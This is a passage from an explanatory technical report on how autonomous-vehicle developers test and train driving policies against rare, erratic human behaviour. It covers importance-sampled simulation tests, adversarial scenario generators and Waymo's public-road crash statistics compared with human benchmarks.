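where $w_q$ is the weight under the distribution that the network is learning, and $w_b$ is the weight under a fixed distribution that generates the training runs. Averaged over those runs, the reward equals minus the variance of the final estimate, apart from a constant. The network therefore earns most by avoiding crashes with large weights, which it can do by making likely crashes frequent.

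The fixed distribution is important because when the team let the network generate its own training runs, crashes became much more frequent during training, but the finished test underestimated the crash rate.

The team checked the method in simulation by comparing 234 million ordinary runs with 3.15 million weighted ones. The crash rates agreed within the precision of the test, as did the mix of crash types and the impact speeds. This is good evidence that the correction works. But both sets of runs used the same model of natural traffic, so their agreement doesn't show that the model is right.

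The researchers then tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware, on two tracks in Michigan: a 4 km motorway loop and Mcity, the University of Michigan's mock town. All the traffic around the car was simulated and reacted to its movements, so collisions with that traffic did no damage. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) gives a driver running a red light as an example of the dangerous moments kept in the training data.

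The table shows how many runs each test needed for a 90% confidence interval extending 30% to either side of the estimate. Ordinary sampling reaches this precision after roughly 20 to 30 crashes.

| Test | Ordinary runs | Weighted runs | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| NADE, IDM-based car, 400 m of motorway | 43.9 million | 87,400 | 500 |
| NADE, reinforcement learning car, 400 m of motorway | 141 million | 23,200 | 6,000 |
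| Dense learning, 400 m of two-lane motorway | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Dense learning, 25 km of three-lane motorway | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Dense learning, German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Dense learning, real car on motorway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Dense learning, real car at Mcity | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On short motorway runs, dense learning needed about as many runs as NADE did for the IDM-based car. Dense learning's main advantage is that it also works on long trips and more complicated roads.

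The track results are the most impressive and the hardest to check, because nobody can drive a real car around a track 20 million times for comparison. The confidence interval is calculated from the same 156 or 117 runs as the estimate, so neither reflects any weakness in the car that those runs failed to expose.

### Several unlikely events in a row

Some crashes require more than one person to behave badly. If a dangerous cut-in and an inattentive driver behind the ego vehicle each occur in 1 run in 10,000, independently, both occur in 1 run in 100 million. If each is made to happen in 1 run in 10, both occur in 1 run in 100, and each such run is given a weight of one in a million in the estimate.

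*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source simulator that can produce such sequences. It adds "adversities" to ordinary traffic, each with a trigger condition, a behaviour and a probability. For example, a driver who comes within 20 m of a vehicle that is at least 5 m/s slower may fail to react and hit it. Other adversities include a pedestrian who runs across the road against a red light and a driver who fails to yield. The team sets the probabilities so that crashes are as frequent as in real crash records, and dense learning then raises these probabilities during a test.

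In one run, a car cut in sharply in front of an ego vehicle controlled by Autoware, and Autoware braked to a standstill. The other car drove away, Autoware accelerated very slowly, and the driver behind ran into the ego vehicle. The surrounding drivers caused the crash, but Autoware's overcautious reaction made it more likely. In a test that included only the cut-in, the full stop would have counted as a success.

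Sun and colleagues estimated from about 6,000 runs that Autoware would crash 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times as often as a human driver. They gave its planning software the true positions of all other road users, so sensor errors did not affect the result.

The most recent version of this test dates from October 2026. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, propose that independent testers give every driverless system two examinations. One resembles a driving test, with set situations at several levels of difficulty. The other uses TeraSim to estimate a crash rate. They tried both on Autoware in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026).

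Autoware passed 6 of the 14 predefined situations. It never hit a car that cut in or a pedestrian on a crosswalk, but it crashed in 79% of runs with a pedestrian crossing elsewhere and in 71% of runs with an oncoming vehicle that strayed into its lane. The team chose mostly difficult cases and did not weight the results, so these percentages are not real-world crash rates. To keep the cases fair, the team left out any that required harder braking than human drivers had managed in similar situations.

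In the second examination, Autoware crashed 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. More than half of the drop from the earlier figure of 2,000 times comes from a different human benchmark. Sun and colleagues used 1.86 crashes per million miles, and Liu and colleagues used 3.00.

Autoware also crashes too often to show why importance sampling is needed. It crashes once every 535 km, so a developer would see 100 crashes after about 53,000 km of ordinary simulated traffic. Estimating the crash rate with the same precision for a policy that crashes as rarely as a human driver would take more than 50 million km. Importance sampling is most useful for policies that are already good, and their remaining weaknesses are also harder to guess in advance.

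Almost all the work since 2018 described so far comes from one group of researchers centred on the University of Michigan. O'Kelly and colleagues worked separately and found much smaller gains, although their traffic and methods also differed.

### Choosing from recorded driving

A tester can also select cases from recordings instead of altering simulated traffic. The selection has to include unusual cases, because policies are likely to fail on them, but it also has to represent ordinary driving if the tester wants to estimate a crash rate. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents kernel test case sampling, a method that aims to do both.

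They started with about 300,000 random 15-second segments from SHRP 2, the American naturalistic driving study, and the study's more serious crashes. They excluded crashes involving only one vehicle and segments without usable radar data or a nearby vehicle, which left 55,920 ordinary segments and 90 crashes. They described each segment with 48 numbers, such as the car's lowest speed and the smallest distance to another vehicle.

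The method measures the similarity of two segments $z$ and $z'$ with a kernel function such as

$$K(z, z') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z' \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

which is 1 for identical segments and close to 0 for very different ones. The constant $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. To cover a wide range of driving, the method looks for a selection whose members have a low average similarity. It then gives each selected case a weight so that the weighted selection resembles the whole collection as closely as possible. As in importance sampling, the selection contains too many unusual cases and the weights correct for this.

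Qian and colleagues selected 118 cases, including 77 from the most unusual 1% of the collection and all six from the most extreme 0.01%. Of the five other methods they tried, one covered the extremes better but represented ordinary driving far worse. Three matched ordinary driving more closely but picked few unusual cases.

To get a crash rate, a tester runs the driving system on all 118 cases and calculates

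$$\text{rate} = \Gamma\,\frac{\sum_j \lambda_j F_j}{\sum_j \lambda_j d_j}$$

where $F_j$ is 1 if the system crashes in case $j$ and 0 otherwise, $\lambda_j$ is the weight of the case and $d_j$ its distance. The factor $\Gamma$ corrects for the deliberate surplus of crashes in the collection and for the segments that the team left out. Dividing by the human crash rate in SHRP 2 gives what they call the scaling risk, which is 1 for a system as safe as the human drivers.

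As a check, the team counted as failures the cases in which the human driver had crashed. The scaling risk should then be 1, and it came to 1.18, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.44 to 3.14. The method is therefore about right on average, but with 118 cases it can't distinguish a system twice as safe as people from one twice as dangerous.

The result also depends heavily on which cases a system fails. In two hypothetical examples, failing five very unusual cases gave a scaling risk close to zero, while failing five less unusual cases gave 13.9. No actual driving system was tested. A system that passed all 118 cases would get a scaling risk of zero, which is far too favourable.

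For erratic behaviour, the main limitation is that ninety crashes can't include many of the ways people drive badly. The 48 numbers also don't record whether the other driver was paying attention. But every case really happened, so a developer knows that people can drive like that.

### When the assumed frequencies are wrong

Importance sampling corrects for the difference between the test and the assumed traffic. It can't correct for a difference between the assumed traffic and the real world. In the worked example, the estimate is really a product:

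$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{10{,}000}}_{\text{assumed}} \times \underbrace{\frac{1}{100}}_{\text{measured}} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

The simulation measures only how often a cut-in leads to a crash. If real drivers cut in five times as often as assumed, the true crash rate is five in a million and the estimate is five times too low. The test would still produce about 100 crashes in 100,000 runs and a standard error of 10%, so no one could detect the mistake from its results. More runs would reduce the standard error without correcting the estimate.

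An error of this size is quite possible, because road studies seldom count a specific kind of misbehaviour accurately, and a traffic model's training loss barely changes when the model produces a rare move a hundred times less often than real road users do.

The estimated crash rate also depends on the shape of the distribution's tail. Under a normal distribution, a deviation of at least five standard deviations is about 80,000 times rarer than one of at least two. If the probability is instead inversely proportional to the cube of the deviation, it is only about 16 times rarer. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) compared the two kinds of tail in large simulations of human and automated driving. Simulated vehicles crashed significantly less often than real ones when their behaviour was normally distributed, but their crash rates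 were statistically consistent with real data when the tail followed a power law. A developer who fits a normal distribution to everyday driving could therefore badly underestimate the crash rate, even if the distribution fits nearly all of the data well.

The most extreme error is a probability of zero. If the assumed traffic has no red-light runners, a run with one has a weight of $0/q(x) = 0$. Even if a tester adds a red-light runner by hand, any crash it causes adds nothing to the estimate. In NADE, nobody brakes harder than 4 m/s², because the lowest acceleration on the list is −4 m/s². The driver in the earlier example who cut in and then braked at 6 m/s² could never appear, however the program altered the probabilities.

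TeraSim's adversities are a partial remedy. Writing a behaviour into the simulator gives it a probability above zero, and crash records help set that probability. Liu and colleagues report that human drivers in their simulation crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. As with NeuralNDE, the close match results from calibration, so it doesn't independently confirm the model.

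Crash records also can't separate how often people make mistakes from how often others prevent a crash. Suppose the records show that cut-ins between human drivers cause one crash per million runs. A model in which 1 run in 10,000 has a cut-in and 1% of cut-ins lead to a crash fits the records. So does a model in which 5 runs in 10,000 have a cut-in and 0.2% of cut-ins lead to a crash. A driving policy that crashes in 1% of cut-ins would have an estimated crash rate of one per million runs in the first model and five per million in the second. To tell which model is right, a developer needs to know how often people cut in without causing a crash, which only cameras and roadside sensors can record.

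To guard against a wrong assumed frequency, the developer can calculate the result for several frequencies by reweighting the runs already done, with no new simulation. If cut-ins could plausibly be anywhere from half to five times as common as assumed, the estimate in the example becomes a range of 0.5 to 5 crashes per million runs. O'Kelly and colleagues point out that the method still finds dangerous situations efficiently even when the frequencies are wrong. The developer then has a list of failures to fix, as with an adversarial search, but no reliable crash rate.

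### Crashes that the stand-in doesn't predict

NADE uses an estimate of what would make a stand-in driver crash to select which behaviour to make frequent. A learned policy may have weaknesses that an IDM-based stand-in doesn't share. Suppose the policy in the worked example also crashes in one run in a million when a car ahead indicates but doesn't change lanes, which brings its true crash rate to two in a million. If the sampling distribution makes this harmless-looking behaviour a hundred times rarer, 100,000 runs have only about a 0.1% chance of including a crash of this kind.

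In almost every test, the estimate would therefore be one in a million, half the true rate. In about one test in a thousand, the crash would occur with a weight of 100 and raise the estimate to about one in a thousand. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many tests equals the true rate, but a developer who runs the test once would almost certainly get the wrong answer.

The constant $\varepsilon$ in NADE's formula prevents such large weights. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, no manoeuvre becomes less than half as likely as in natural traffic, so one altered decision has a weight of at most 2. However, the unexpected crash would still occur only about once in two million runs, so a test of 100,000 runs would usually miss it. For crashes that the stand-in doesn't predict, NADE is no faster than ordinary sampling. Feng and colleagues suggest basing the stand-in on tests of earlier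 versions of the same driving system, which should help with weaknesses that carry over between versions.

A better predictor of danger would also help. Bai and colleagues argue that a predictor has to miss few dangerous moments and raise few false alarms. In a weighted test, missing a dangerous moment leaves a kind of crash rare, while a false alarm makes the program alter a decision for no benefit, which adds another factor to the run's weight.

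These factors multiply over long trips. NADE altered about 6.5 decisions per mile around the IDM-based car, which is 1.6 in a 400 m run and would be about 100 in a 25 km trip. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, each altered decision in which the other driver behaves normally doubles the weight, so the weight of a crash at the end of the trip could in theory reach $2^{100}$. If the program instead makes a driver misbehave in only 1% of these moments, normal behaviour has a weight of 1/0.99, and the product of 100 such factors is only about 2.7. In dense learning, the network can learn how often to intervene, which may be why the method still worked over 25 km.

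Testers can also keep the weights under control by making the runs short. At motorway speed, a 400 m run lasts less than 20 seconds. That is long enough for a cut-in, but the run could end before the ego vehicle has stopped, hesitated and been hit from behind.

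## Training on rare behaviour made frequent

A developer who knows which behaviour makes a policy crash can train the policy on more of it, but this may not remove the underlying weakness, as with the Go program KataGo. In the University of Michigan's *Self-driving cars* (2026), Henry Liu describes a similar "seesaw problem" in driving. Engineers train a policy on variations of one failure, and later another side of the same problem or a completely new one turns up.

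Liu's group tries to avoid this by training on near-misses as well as crashes, an approach that Liu and Feng argued for in 2022. In simulated tests, near-misses are about a thousand times as common as crashes. The University of Michigan reports a 90% improvement in safety performance at the Mcity test track, but doesn't explain how the team measured the improvement or whether the test traffic resembled the training traffic.

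### Learning more from some moments than others

The cheapest way to give a policy more practice with rare events is to change which of its experiences it learns from. Many reinforcement learning programs train a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward the policy will collect from a given situation onwards. The advantage of an action measures how much better or worse things went than the critic predicted. In its simplest form it is

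$$A_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at that step, $V(s)$ is the critic's prediction for situation $s$, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. On an empty straight road the prediction is nearly always right, so the advantage is close to zero and the sample barely changes the policy. When a car runs a red light and the policy brakes just in time, or just too late, the advantage is large.

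Gigaflow's method, advantage filtering, discards up to 80% of samples, choosing those with the smallest advantages, positive or negative. *TerraZero* draws short stretches of driving at random instead, giving stretch $i$ the probability

$$p_i \propto \Big(\sum_t |A_{i,t}|\Big)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose that 999 of 1,000 stretches each have a total advantage of 1, the other contains a red-light runner and has a total of 100, and $\alpha = 1$. The program then draws the stretch with the red-light runner 9.1% of the time, 91 times as often as under even sampling. To limit the distortion, it multiplies the effect of each stretch by $(Np_i)^{-\beta}$, where $N$ is the number of stretches. At $\beta = 1$, the stretch with the red-light runner has a weight of 1/91, which cancels the oversampling on average, as in importance sampling. TerraZero raises $\beta$ gradually during training, so early updates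 exaggerate the unusual stretches more than later ones do.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared networks that each trained for 24 hours on a strategy game, with 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the samples kept. The filtered networks ended 150 to 250 points stronger on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. Filtering made each update faster, so the program could play more games in that time. For the same amount of simulated play, all four settings learned about equally fast. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also describe their gain as higher throughput with no loss in what the policy learns from a given amount of driving.

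None of this adds new behaviour. If every simulated driver can see the ego vehicle, prioritised sampling cannot produce one who can't. Choosing whole scenes has a similar limit. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) takes the starting positions and goals for its self-play training from Waymo's recordings, so the policy can practise only situations that develop from those starting points. TerraZero's scripted jaywalkers and crash sites do add events, and the sampling then determines how much the policy learns from them.

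One useful side effect of advantage-based sampling is that the program stops spending time on situations that always end in a crash. Once the critic has learned to predict the crash, the outcome matches the prediction and the advantage falls to about zero.

### Attackers that adapt to the policy

Closed-loop adversarial training does add behaviour. It alternates between two steps: a generator changes how other road users move so that the current policy does badly, and the policy then trains in the resulting scenes. In principle this solves

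$$\max_{\theta}\,\min_{\psi}\; J(\pi_\theta, \psi)$$

where $J$ is the total reward that policy $\pi_\theta$ can expect when the generator has parameters $\psi$. The generator has to keep changing, because a policy that has learned to handle one kind of cut-in gains little from seeing it again.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents a system of this kind called ADV-0. A network that predicts motion proposes several paths for another vehicle in a recorded scene. For each path $k$, the program estimates the reward $J_k$ that the policy would collect, by comparing the path with the policy's own recent drives through that scene. It then picks a path with probability

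$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-J_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-J_j/\tau}}$$

If three paths would leave the policy with rewards of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature $\tau$ of 0.1 gives the most damaging path, the one with reward 0.1, an 84% chance of being chosen. At $\tau = 5$ the three are almost equally likely, and as $\tau$ approaches zero the chance of choosing the most damaging path approaches 100%. Policies trained at $\tau = 0.1$ did best. Those trained with $\tau$ near zero did less well, probably because the attacks were too severe for policies that had not yet learned much.

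ADV-0 also updates the network that proposes the paths. It compares paths in pairs, makes the more damaging one more probable, and penalises the network for moving far from its original predictions. Because it targets the policy's whole reward, it also finds scenes in which the policy stalls or leaves the road without hitting anyone.

### Problems that the teacher can solve

A generator that earns its reward only from the policy's failures has no reason to leave a way out. In 2024, Zhang, Biswas and colleagues, in *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play*, proposed an arrangement that gives it one. A teacher policy controls some of the cars in a scene and a student policy controls the rest. The program then runs the scene again with the teacher driving every car. Leaving out a term that rewards realistic driving, the teacher's reward is

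$$R_T = C_{\text{student}} - C_{\text{teacher}}$$

where $C_{\text{student}}$ is the expected number of student cars that collide in the first run, and $C_{\text{teacher}}$ is the expected number of cars that collide in the second. With one student car, a scene that the student fails and the teacher solves earns 1. An easy scene earns 0. If the student's car is doomed whoever drives it, the scene earns −1, because the second run counts both that car and the one it collides with. As the student improves, the teacher has to find new problems to keep earning reward.

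The teacher could run a red light when the student drives the other car, but stop when the teacher also drives the other car. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues replay the hostile car's movements from one run in the other, so that both policies face the same red-light runner. They also describe a version with separate networks for the hostile cars and for the demonstration, which prevents the teacher from knowing in advance what the hostile cars will do.

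They prove that if neither policy can improve further, the student fails a solvable scene only when every solution is much less like human driving than the failure is. Real training may never reach that point. The result also ties the student to recorded behaviour, so an emergency swerve that people rarely make could count as too unrealistic to learn.

### Crash rates in three trials

Three trials in 2026 measured how often trained policies crash in ordinary and hard traffic. All three used Waymo's recordings and created the hard traffic by changing how other vehicles move.

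Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, trained on 382 scenes and tested on 98 others. Their system, AlignADV, favours attacks a driver could survive, then selects the scenes the current policy is most likely to fail. They mainly compare it with CAT, an earlier method that looks for the path most likely to cause a collision. The ADV-0 trial also used CAT for comparison and averaged results over six reinforcement learning algorithms, with five runs each.

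Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 400 training scenes and 100 test scenes in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*. Their system, SAGE-RL, has a group of networks that predict the next few steps. It combines the predicted chance of an accident with the networks' uncertainty, and if the result passes a threshold, a separately trained expert policy takes over the driving. The threshold is lower where recent predictions have been poor. The learner then imitates the expert, giving most weight to actions that the critic rates above the learner's own. Hu and colleagues compared SAGE-RL with SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and FNI-RL, which also predicts danger but has no expert.

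The table gives the share of runs with a crash in the test scenes. For ADV-0, the hard traffic consists of its own attacks.

| Trial | Training | Ordinary traffic | Hard traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignADV | Replayed traffic | 18.7% | 40.3% |
| AlignADV | CAT | 16.0% | 35.8% |
| AlignADV | Survivable attacks, random order | 14.8% | 33.3% |
| AlignADV | Full system | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| ADV-0 | Replayed traffic | 20.9% | 37.4% |
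| ADV-0 | CAT | 18.3% | 33.2% |
| ADV-0 | Full system | 15.9% | 28.9% |
| SAGE-RL | SAC | 21.2% | 43.8% |
| SAGE-RL | FNI-RL | 12.4% | 29.0% |
| SAGE-RL | Full system | 8.8% | 13.2% |

Training with attacks reduced crashes in both ordinary and hard traffic in the first two trials, so neither shows a trade-off between the two at this level. SAGE-RL has the lowest crash rates, but Hu and colleagues did not compare training with and without attacks. Their result measures the benefit of having an expert take over, and they do not score the expert separately.

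They also report a case in which exposure alone was not enough. In CARLA, a policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning still hit a pedestrian who repeatedly stepped out from behind a parked lorry, even after long practice. SAGE-RL learned to handle the hazard with help from an expert that had learned from human drivers. Both policies had practised on the same hazard used in the test.

All these policies were weak to begin with. The ones trained on replayed traffic crashed in about one ordinary scene in five, whereas Gigaflow's policy collided in about 0.42% of its Waymax scenes. The simulators and rules differ, but hardly enough to explain a gap that large. AlignADV's training lasted at most a million steps, or 28 hours of driving at ten steps a second, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500 years. A policy with 28 hours of practice is still learning how to drive, and more varied traffic may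 improve its driving in general. These trials can't show whether a policy that rarely crashes would still benefit from attacks without developing new weaknesses.

### When no action helps

Mei and colleagues argue that unsolvable scenes damage training. If the policy crashes whether it brakes, swerves or carries on, the penalty doesn't indicate which action was best. The policy may instead learn to avoid whatever it was doing earlier, such as driving at a normal speed near other cars.

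To find these scenes, they ran a rule-based expert through each one. A scene counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route. They then trained the generator to prefer the solvable path in pairs where only one was solvable. The number of unsolvable paths fell from 606 to 20, but the attacks remained just as close, with an average minimum time to collision of about 0.58 seconds both before and after.

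The 606 unsolvable paths were only 4% of all candidate paths, of which there were 32 for each of the 480 scenes. But CAT picks the candidate most likely to cause a crash, so unsolvable paths probably made up more than 4% of the paths used in training. Removing them lowered the crash rate by 1.2 percentage points in ordinary traffic and 2.5 in hard traffic. Results varied by 1.3 to 2.6 points from run to run, so the benefit of this step alone is uncertain.

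The expert is also an imperfect test of whether a scene is solvable. It is given the exact future path of every other vehicle, so it can start braking for a red-light runner before any real driver would suspect danger. But it follows its planned route and responds to danger only by braking or accelerating, so a scene that requires a swerve counts as unsolvable.

Solvability matters more once the program starts favouring scenes that the policy fails. AlignADV predicts the policy's chance of success $\hat p$ in each scene and selects scenes in proportion to $1-\hat p$. A scene with a 20% chance of success therefore comes up eight times as often as one with a 90% chance, and an unsolvable scene comes up most often. Advantage filtering would eventually drop the unsolvable scene, but under this rule it keeps coming up unless something else removes it.

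The program bases its predictions on what the policy would do in 149 standard situations and on the policy's planned actions in the scene. The predictions were right 73% of the time overall, and 88.5% of the time in the tenth of cases with the highest predicted chance of failure. The full system took about 564,000 steps to bring the crash rate in ordinary traffic below 16%, while CAT took 950,000.

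### The price of expecting the worst

Even solvable attacks can make a policy too cautious, because training makes them much more common than they are on real roads. Suppose a policy approaching a green light earns 1 for crossing at full speed and 0.9 for slowing enough to stop for anyone who runs the red. A crash costs 10. If a fraction $q$ of crossings involve a red-light runner whom the policy can't detect in time at full speed, crossing at full speed is worth

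$$(1-q) \times 1 - q \times 10 = 1 - 11q$$

Full speed is better when $q$ is below about 0.9%. If training puts a red-light runner in 10% of crossings, full speed is worth −0.1 and the policy learns to slow down at every green light.

In a test, importance weights correct for making rare behaviour too frequent. Closed-loop adversarial training normally has no such correction, because it trains the policy to do well against the attacker. In this example, making red-light runners a thousand times too common has about the same effect as making the crash penalty a thousand times larger. A developer may want some of the extra caution this produces, but should choose the amount deliberately.

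The policy can avoid the trade-off if it can tell a red-light runner from other drivers early enough. It can then slow down for a car that approaches a red light too fast and cross normally the rest of the time. This only works if the simulated red-light runner behaves realistically before reaching the junction. If the dangerous behaviour begins without warning, the policy can only protect itself by leaving more room around everyone.

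The trials provide little direct evidence on excessive caution. AlignADV increased the average share of the route completed in ordinary traffic from 73.7% to 79.3%, and ADV-0 raised it from 69.2% to 74.2%. But crashing ends a drive early, so fewer crashes would raise these figures even if the policy drove more timidly. When Mei and colleagues chose scenes by a fixed measure of difficulty instead of at random, the crash rate stayed at about 15% but route completion fell from 77.8% to 74.5%, which may reflect more cautious driving.

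Hu and colleagues found that SAGE-RL averaged 8.8 m/s in ordinary traffic, 5% slower than SAC, and had 58% fewer collisions. That seems a reasonable trade-off, though they acknowledge that expert takeovers can make early training more conservative. The policy can also become less cautious with practice. In a test with a small wheeled robot, the expert usually stopped abruptly when a moving obstacle cut across its path. Over nine rounds of practice, the robot learned to pass behind the obstacle without stopping. This is quicker, but it depends on the obstacle continuing to move, just as the Tartu policy's habit of passing behind pedestrians depends on them continuing to walk.

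The scenes last only eight or nine seconds, so they may also end before excessive caution has consequences, such as the rear-end crash that followed Autoware's full stop in TeraSim.

### Testing on someone else's hard cases

A policy may learn the patterns of the generator used to train it without becoming safer around erratic people. The hard-traffic results for AlignADV and SAGE-RL don't rule this out. Their test scenes were new, but the dangerous behaviour in them came from generated attacks like those in training.

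ADV-0's trial tested each policy against attacks from several generators. Compared with training on replayed traffic, training with ADV-0 cut the crash rate from 37.4% to 28.9% against its own attacks, from 36.8% to 27.1% against CAT's, and from 31.0% to 21.7% against attacks based on a simple heuristic. The improvement was at least as large against the other two generators as against ADV-0's own, so the policy had learned more than how to handle one generator's attacks. Most of the improvement did not depend on updating the generator during training. Averaged over five kinds of test traffic, the crash rate was 32.0% with replay training, 25.8% with attacks from a fixed ADV-0 generator, and 24.0% when the generator kept adapting. But all these generators produce attacks on the ego vehicle in Waymo scenes, and none models a driver who is drunk or looking at a phone.

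*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* also offers a mathematical guarantee that the policy's reward in real traffic satisfies

$$J_{\text{real}} \ge J_{\text{attack}} - \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{D}$$

Here $V_{\max}$ is the highest value any situation can have, and $D$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the attacks from the original traffic model. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a divergence of only 0.01, the amount subtracted is 14 times $V_{\max}$, so the guarantee is almost useless. It also assumes that real traffic stays close to the original model, which is doubtful for behaviour that is very rare in the model's training data.

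Only two of the projects clearly tested their policies on hard cases that no attack generator had produced. Zhang and colleagues, mostly from the self-driving company Waabi, trained policies on motorway recordings and tested them on more than 100 hand-designed scenes, including aggressive cut-ins, hard braking by the car ahead and vehicles stopped on the hard shoulder. Asymmetric self-play reduced collisions in these scenes, without training on them, and in ordinary traffic. A separate driving system that works from sensor data, trained with the teacher's scenes, reached its goals more often and crashed less than versions trained on real data alone or with conventional adversarial methods.

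The other independent test used naturally occurring rare cases from Waymo's recordings. The ADV-0 paper selected scenes with a time to collision below 0.4 seconds, a post-encroachment time below one second, very abrupt driving or an unusual pattern of movement. When the surrounding traffic could react, policies trained with ADV-0 had near-misses in 63% of these scenes, compared with 83% after training with CAT and 90% after training on replayed traffic. Their average minimum time to collision was 0.99 seconds, compared with 0.59 after replay training, and they drove more smoothly.

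This is better evidence of general improvement than any score against generated attacks, but it covers only near-misses, not collisions. A policy could lower its near-miss rate by crashing instead, although the longer times to collision make that unlikely here. The selection criteria also pick out danger more readily than erratic behaviour, since a tight merge between two attentive drivers can meet them. The hand-designed scenes do contain misbehaviour, because their designers chose it, but they are all on motorways and so can't show how a policy copes with a red-light runner at a junction.

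## What the records of driverless cars on public roads show

Driverless taxis share the road with drunk, distracted and reckless people, so their crash records cover behaviour that simulators mostly lack. The largest published US record is Waymo's. The company reports on its safety page that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 3,600 near-crashes with vehicles crossing at junctions, based on the rate in the 100-Car study.

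### Crash rates and who calculated them

Waymo's cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% lower than the 3.77 for human drivers. They had 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with an expected 58 at the human rate. Deaths alone are too rare to compare. *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026) gives a US average of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, or about three over Waymo's whole distance.

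Waymo's own researchers built the human benchmark. They used police-reported crashes and the distance driven in the same counties, kept only passenger vehicles, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. NHTSA estimates that people never report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so the researchers multiplied the police count of those crashes by about 1.5. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day.

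The human benchmark also covers all drivers, including drunk and inattentive ones. Sober, always attentive drivers would be a harder standard to meet, but nobody knows how many miles they drive, so Waymo can't calculate their crash rate.

The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covered the first 56.7 million miles, and Waymo's current figures use the same methods. Waymo employees wrote the paper, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published one in July 2026. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* used the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA, and counted only crashes that an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024,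 a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though the sample was small. For injury crashes, IIHS found an 81% reduction, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. IIHS couldn't calculate a rate for any other company, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of liability insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. Injury claims were 92% below the human rate, and 90% below the rate for people driving the newest cars. Liability claims depend on who was to blame, so they are weaker evidence of how well the cars avoid crashes caused by other people's mistakes.

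### Crashes that other drivers began

Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so its totals don't show what share other road users caused, though the crash types allow a rough estimate. The human benchmark counts every vehicle in a crash. In a typical two-car collision only one driver made a mistake, so about half of the vehicles counted should have drivers who did nothing wrong. A car that never made a mistake, but handled other people's mistakes only as well as an average driver, would therefore have about half as many crashes as the benchmark.

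| Crash type | Outcome | Human benchmark | Half the benchmark | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | Injury | 404 | 202 | 15 |
| Side contact | Injury | 68 | 34 | 12 |
| Front-to-rear | Injury | 169 | 85 | 88 |
| Head-on | Airbag in any vehicle | 13 | 6.5 | 9 |

Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at junctions, far fewer than 202. Even if the cars never made a mistake, that alone would not explain the difference. Unless other drivers behaved unusually well around them, the cars must also have avoided more than 90% of the crashes that other people's errors would have caused. Drivers who run red lights cause some of these crashes, so this is the best evidence from real roads that a driving system can cope with such drivers.

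Waymo has no comparable advantage when other vehicles hit its cars from behind, which seems to happen about as often as it does to human-driven cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the types of crash that driverless and human-driven vehicles have, using reports from all the US operators that must file them. In the more serious rear-end crashes, a driverless car ran into the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times that another vehicle ran into it. If the same ratio holds for Waymo's 88 front-to-rear crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo car in about 78 of them. Human-driven cars would have had about 85 crashes of that kind.

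The driverless car may have contributed to some of those crashes by braking abruptly. Jang found no sign of this, but the test was indirect. It showed only that driverless cars were no more likely than human-driven ones to be stationary when another vehicle hit them from behind. In other types of crash, they were stationary far more often. In crashes between vehicles crossing at a junction, for example, the driverless car was stationary at impact 20% of the time, compared with 0.4% for human-driven cars. It may have detected the danger and stopped, or it may have stopped in the other vehicle's path.

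The operators write these crash reports themselves, and their wording can affect an analysis. Jang used a language model to classify the written accounts. The recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only 7 of those that way. Jang therefore based the rear-end ratio on the recorded points of contact.

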